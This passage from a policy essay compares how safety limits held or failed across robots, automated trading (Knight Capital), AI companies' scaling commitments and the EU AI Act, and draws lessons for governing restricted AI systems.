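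v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m(robot) + 1/m(body).

For a brief blow to the chest, the force limit F is 280 newtons, the chest's stiffness k is 25,000 newtons per metre and the body's effective mass is 40 kilograms. A robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms may move at up to about 0.63 metres per second, and one with an effective mass of 40 kilograms at up to about 0.4 metres per second. An industrial robot behind a fence can move much faster.

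The calculation applies to a blunt arm, but a robot holding a knife would be dangerous at any useful speed. The 2025 revision of the main international standard therefore replaced the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", since safety depends on what the robot is doing as well as its design. According to the International Federation of Robotics, collaborative models made up about a tenth of new industrial robots in 2023.

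Companies did remove the cage, but they had to accept a different limit that engineers could measure. This is the most encouraging of the six cases for anyone who wants AI restrictions to loosen safely. However, it depended on identifying the harm the cage prevented and measuring it in volunteers, and nobody has a measured limit like the 280-newton figure for the harm a misleading letter can do.

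### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest American stock traders, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. In its 2013 order against the company, the Securities and Exchange Commission described how this happened.

Knight had installed new software for its order system on seven of eight servers. On the eighth, a signal meant for the new software switched on an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function was supposed to stop sending orders once a customer's request had been filled, but engineers had since moved the part that kept count, so the function did not stop. In response to 212 customer requests, Knight made about 4 million trades and built up positions worth about $6.6 billion.

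Knight Capital's systems sent 97 automatic emails mentioning the error before trading began, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. When engineers tried to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers malfunction in the same way.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, less than a three-thousandth of what the account ended up holding. But like the code freeze at Replit and Tesla's warning about unsuitable roads, the limit was only stated in words. No software connected it to the system that sent orders.

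The SEC's *market access rule*, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to block orders automatically if they exceeded set credit or capital limits or appeared to be mistakes. Knight became the first company that the SEC punished under the rule and paid $12 million. The trading loss was 38 times as large, and because of it Knight lost its independence within a year. The prospect of losing the whole company had not made Knight connect the limit, because its managers had not noticed the risk, so a larger fine probably would not have done so either.

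Regulators have since added more controls. Since 2018, European rules have required trading firms to test their algorithms and to have a "kill" function that cancels all outstanding orders at once. These limits have held better, though not perfectly. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who wanted to sell $58 million of shares accidentally entered an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an algorithm that sold in small portions, and the trader cancelled the order after it had sold $1.4 billion. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million because he could dismiss a long list of warnings without reading it.

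No person could approve 4 million trades in 45 minutes, so limits on high-speed trading have to be in software and simple enough to check instantly, such as a maximum dollar amount.

### Promises by AI companies

The first five limits had some outside authority behind them. AI companies' promises about their most powerful models have mostly had none.

In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards required at each. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This was a cap on capability rather than a restriction to narrow tasks, but it also tests whether a company will keep a burdensome limit when its rivals have none.

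The commitment lasted 29 months, until Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026 with a version that omitted it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed a lack of effective regulation as well as competition.

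Anthropic alone decided whether its models had reached a dangerous level, whether its safeguards were adequate, and whether to keep the rule, and no outsider could effectively object. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a "voluntary framework". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July, although a revision can tighten a policy as well as loosen it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything.

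Other companies have moved in the same direction. In February 2025, Google removed its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Two months later, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This clause is more honest than a promise the company would break under pressure, but it lets the least careful competitor set the standard for everyone.

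In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The company's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

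The rise suggests that investors do not always punish restraint, although share prices move for many reasons and six weeks is a short delay. A company that chooses when to pause is also in a different position from one that has promised to pause when its models cross a set threshold. Amodei seems to agree that voluntary steps are not enough. He wants a law that would block companies, including his rivals, from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless their safety and security had improved to match.

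Voluntary promises can lead to laws. GovAI reports that company frameworks were a foundation for legislation in California and New York and for the European Union's AI Act. California's law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to explain any important change publicly, but it does not specify when they must pause.

### Intended purpose in European law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies the idea of intended purpose from medical and other product law to AI in general. It defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. A company that advertises its software for a task therefore can't escape responsibility by leaving that task out of the manual.

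A system's purpose largely determines which duties apply. The Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. The list includes setting prices for life or health insurance but not settling car insurance claims. A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records, and design it so that people can oversee it. Buyers must follow the provider's instructions.

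The Act also encourages restriction directly, by exempting some limited systems from the high-risk duties. A system in one of the listed areas can qualify if it performs only "a narrow procedural task", such as sorting incoming documents, or if it only prepares work for a person to assess. Systems that profile individuals are not exempt. Since providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify, some will probably call a system narrow when it isn't.

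General-purpose models do not fit this scheme well because their makers, unlike the maker of a hip implant, can't list every use in advance. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no rules for such models. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added a separate set, which has applied since August 2025 and is based on what a model can do rather than its intended use. All makers must document their models, with some exceptions for open ones. Those whose models took more than 10^25 operations to train must normally also assess and reduce risks to society as a whole.

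The older idea applies again when somebody puts the model to use. An insurer that adapts a general chatbot to price health cover can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on a maker's duties. It may be unable to fulfil them, since it did not train the model and doesn't know what data went into it. The original maker has to help unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Makers therefore have a reason to forbid such uses in their terms and leave the customer with the risk.

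An employee can also change what an AI system is used for just by making a different request. A clerk given a general assistant for writing letters might ask it which of two applicants to hire. No one has modified the software or declared a new use, and the employer may never find out. By contrast, a doctor who prescribes a drug off-label has medical training and can lose their licence.

The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect, and this limit has already given way once. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. An amendment that came into force six days before the first deadline moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had argued that the technical standards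 companies needed were not ready, and businesses had lobbied for more time. The delay did not repeal the duties.

### Technologies that people declined to use

Five of these six cases involve a limit that somebody weakened, ignored or dropped, but they may overstate how often limits fail, because limits that work attract little attention. Software rejects thousands of mistaken orders in an ordinary week, and reporters don't write about them as they do about the trader whose order shook the European markets.

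Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people remember the weapons arms control failed to stop better than the weapons nobody built. Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, for instance, and abandoned most of them. Historians may also assume that a technology a government gave up because of its risks would never have worked. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, but he has yet to analyse many of them, and some may not qualify. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol engines more masculine, but poor batteries may explain it just as well.

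Researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, have looked for stronger examples. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm that would have fallen on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough values for the three that the group has investigated:

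| Technology | Value given up | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet by geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and campaigners opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements |
| Infecting volunteers to test Covid-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards slowed research |

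AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws several lessons. Social norms restrain people most strongly when they support enforceable rules. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would be fined and would also lose its standing among doctors. Memorable disasters such as Fukushima shape opinion for decades. Regulators are cautious partly because the public blames them for approving something harmful but hardly ever for blocking something good. A technology that people rarely use improves slowly, which makes it easier to keep refusing it. Nuclear plants, for example, stopped getting cheaper after about 1970, when companies built fewer of them.

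In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts adds more examples, such as human cloning, which countries have barely pursued although they never all agreed to stop. She infers that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think, which is a useful reply to Gwern's prediction that agents will inevitably win.

The main weakness of these cases, as AI Impacts acknowledges, is that it's unclear who had an incentive to pursue the technology. Cooling the planet would be worth trillions to humanity, but no company could charge humanity for it, whereas an insurer that replaces its clerks with an AI agent keeps the savings. Maas also notes that past restraint was easier when a technology needed years of investment before it earned anything, when one institution controlled it, or when the public found it repellent. AI doesn't meet the first two conditions, because it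 earns money at every stage and many companies build it.

AI Impacts chose its cases because restraint had occurred, so the cases can show that people sometimes resist a valuable technology, but not how often. The six sector histories have a similar problem. The 737 MAX and Knight Capital are well known because their limits failed so badly.

### What went with survival

| Limit | Who could enforce it | Pressure against it | What happened |
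|---|---|---|---|
| Two pilots in airliners | Aviation regulators | Manufacturers' plans for smaller crews | Held in Europe, and returned for some small US jets |
| Small, rare tail movements on the 737 MAX | The FAA, relying heavily on Boeing's staff | Rivalry with Airbus and the cost of training | Gave way during development, and returned after 346 deaths |
| Approved uses of drugs and devices | The FDA, over companies but not doctors | Patients' needs and company sales | Frequently crossed |
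| Cages around robots | Safety regulators and courts | Floor space and shared work | Partly replaced by limits on speed and force |
| Caps on automated trading | The SEC and other financial regulators | Speed and profit | Failed at Knight, then became stricter |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Only Anthropic | Rivals without the same limit | Dropped after 29 months |

A licensing authority seems to help most. The two-pilot rule survived because manufacturers needed permission to break it, while Anthropic needed no one's permission. But licensing failed at Boeing because the FAA did not understand what had changed. The authority has to see each change and check for itself. The Citation exemptions lasted for decades while hardly anyone looked at the records.

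Regulators restore limits after visible failures. A crash or a $460 million loss has an obvious date and cause, and regulators acted soon after each. But the extra side effects of off-label drugs are spread across millions of patients, and researchers needed 46,000 medical records to detect them. Most errors by a claims assistant, such as small underpayments, would be just as hard to see, so a regulator would have to measure the error rate instead of waiting for a scandal.

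Liability gave robot makers and drug companies a reason to respect limits, but it works only on risks that managers know about. It did much less at Knight Capital, which already had a strong financial reason to avoid its loss but whose managers did not know about the risk.

Limits are also easier to keep when rivals face the same rule. Every European airline must put two pilots in the cockpit, so none loses business by doing so. Anthropic said it dropped its promise partly because no common rule bound its rivals. This fits Drexler's expectation that competition decides how much control people hand over, but it also suggests that a common rule can remove much of the pressure. A government must be willing to enforce that rule on time, and Europe has postponed its own rule for AI.

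The robot cage and the FDA's change control plans for AI suggest that limits are also more likely to hold when there is a safe way to loosen them. Companies that can earn more freedom by presenting evidence have less reason to evade the rule or lobby against it.

Six cases are too few to establish any of this. Even the number of successes is a matter of judgement, since the robot cage could count as a success or a failure. If three limits had held and three had failed, a condition that had no effect but was present in three of the six cases would have a 1 in 20 chance of matching the successes perfectly. A researcher who considered a dozen such conditions would have a 46% chance of finding at least one perfect match. The actual conditions also tend to occur together, because industries whose failures kill people in public usually acquire regulators, lawsuits and common rules at about the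 same time.
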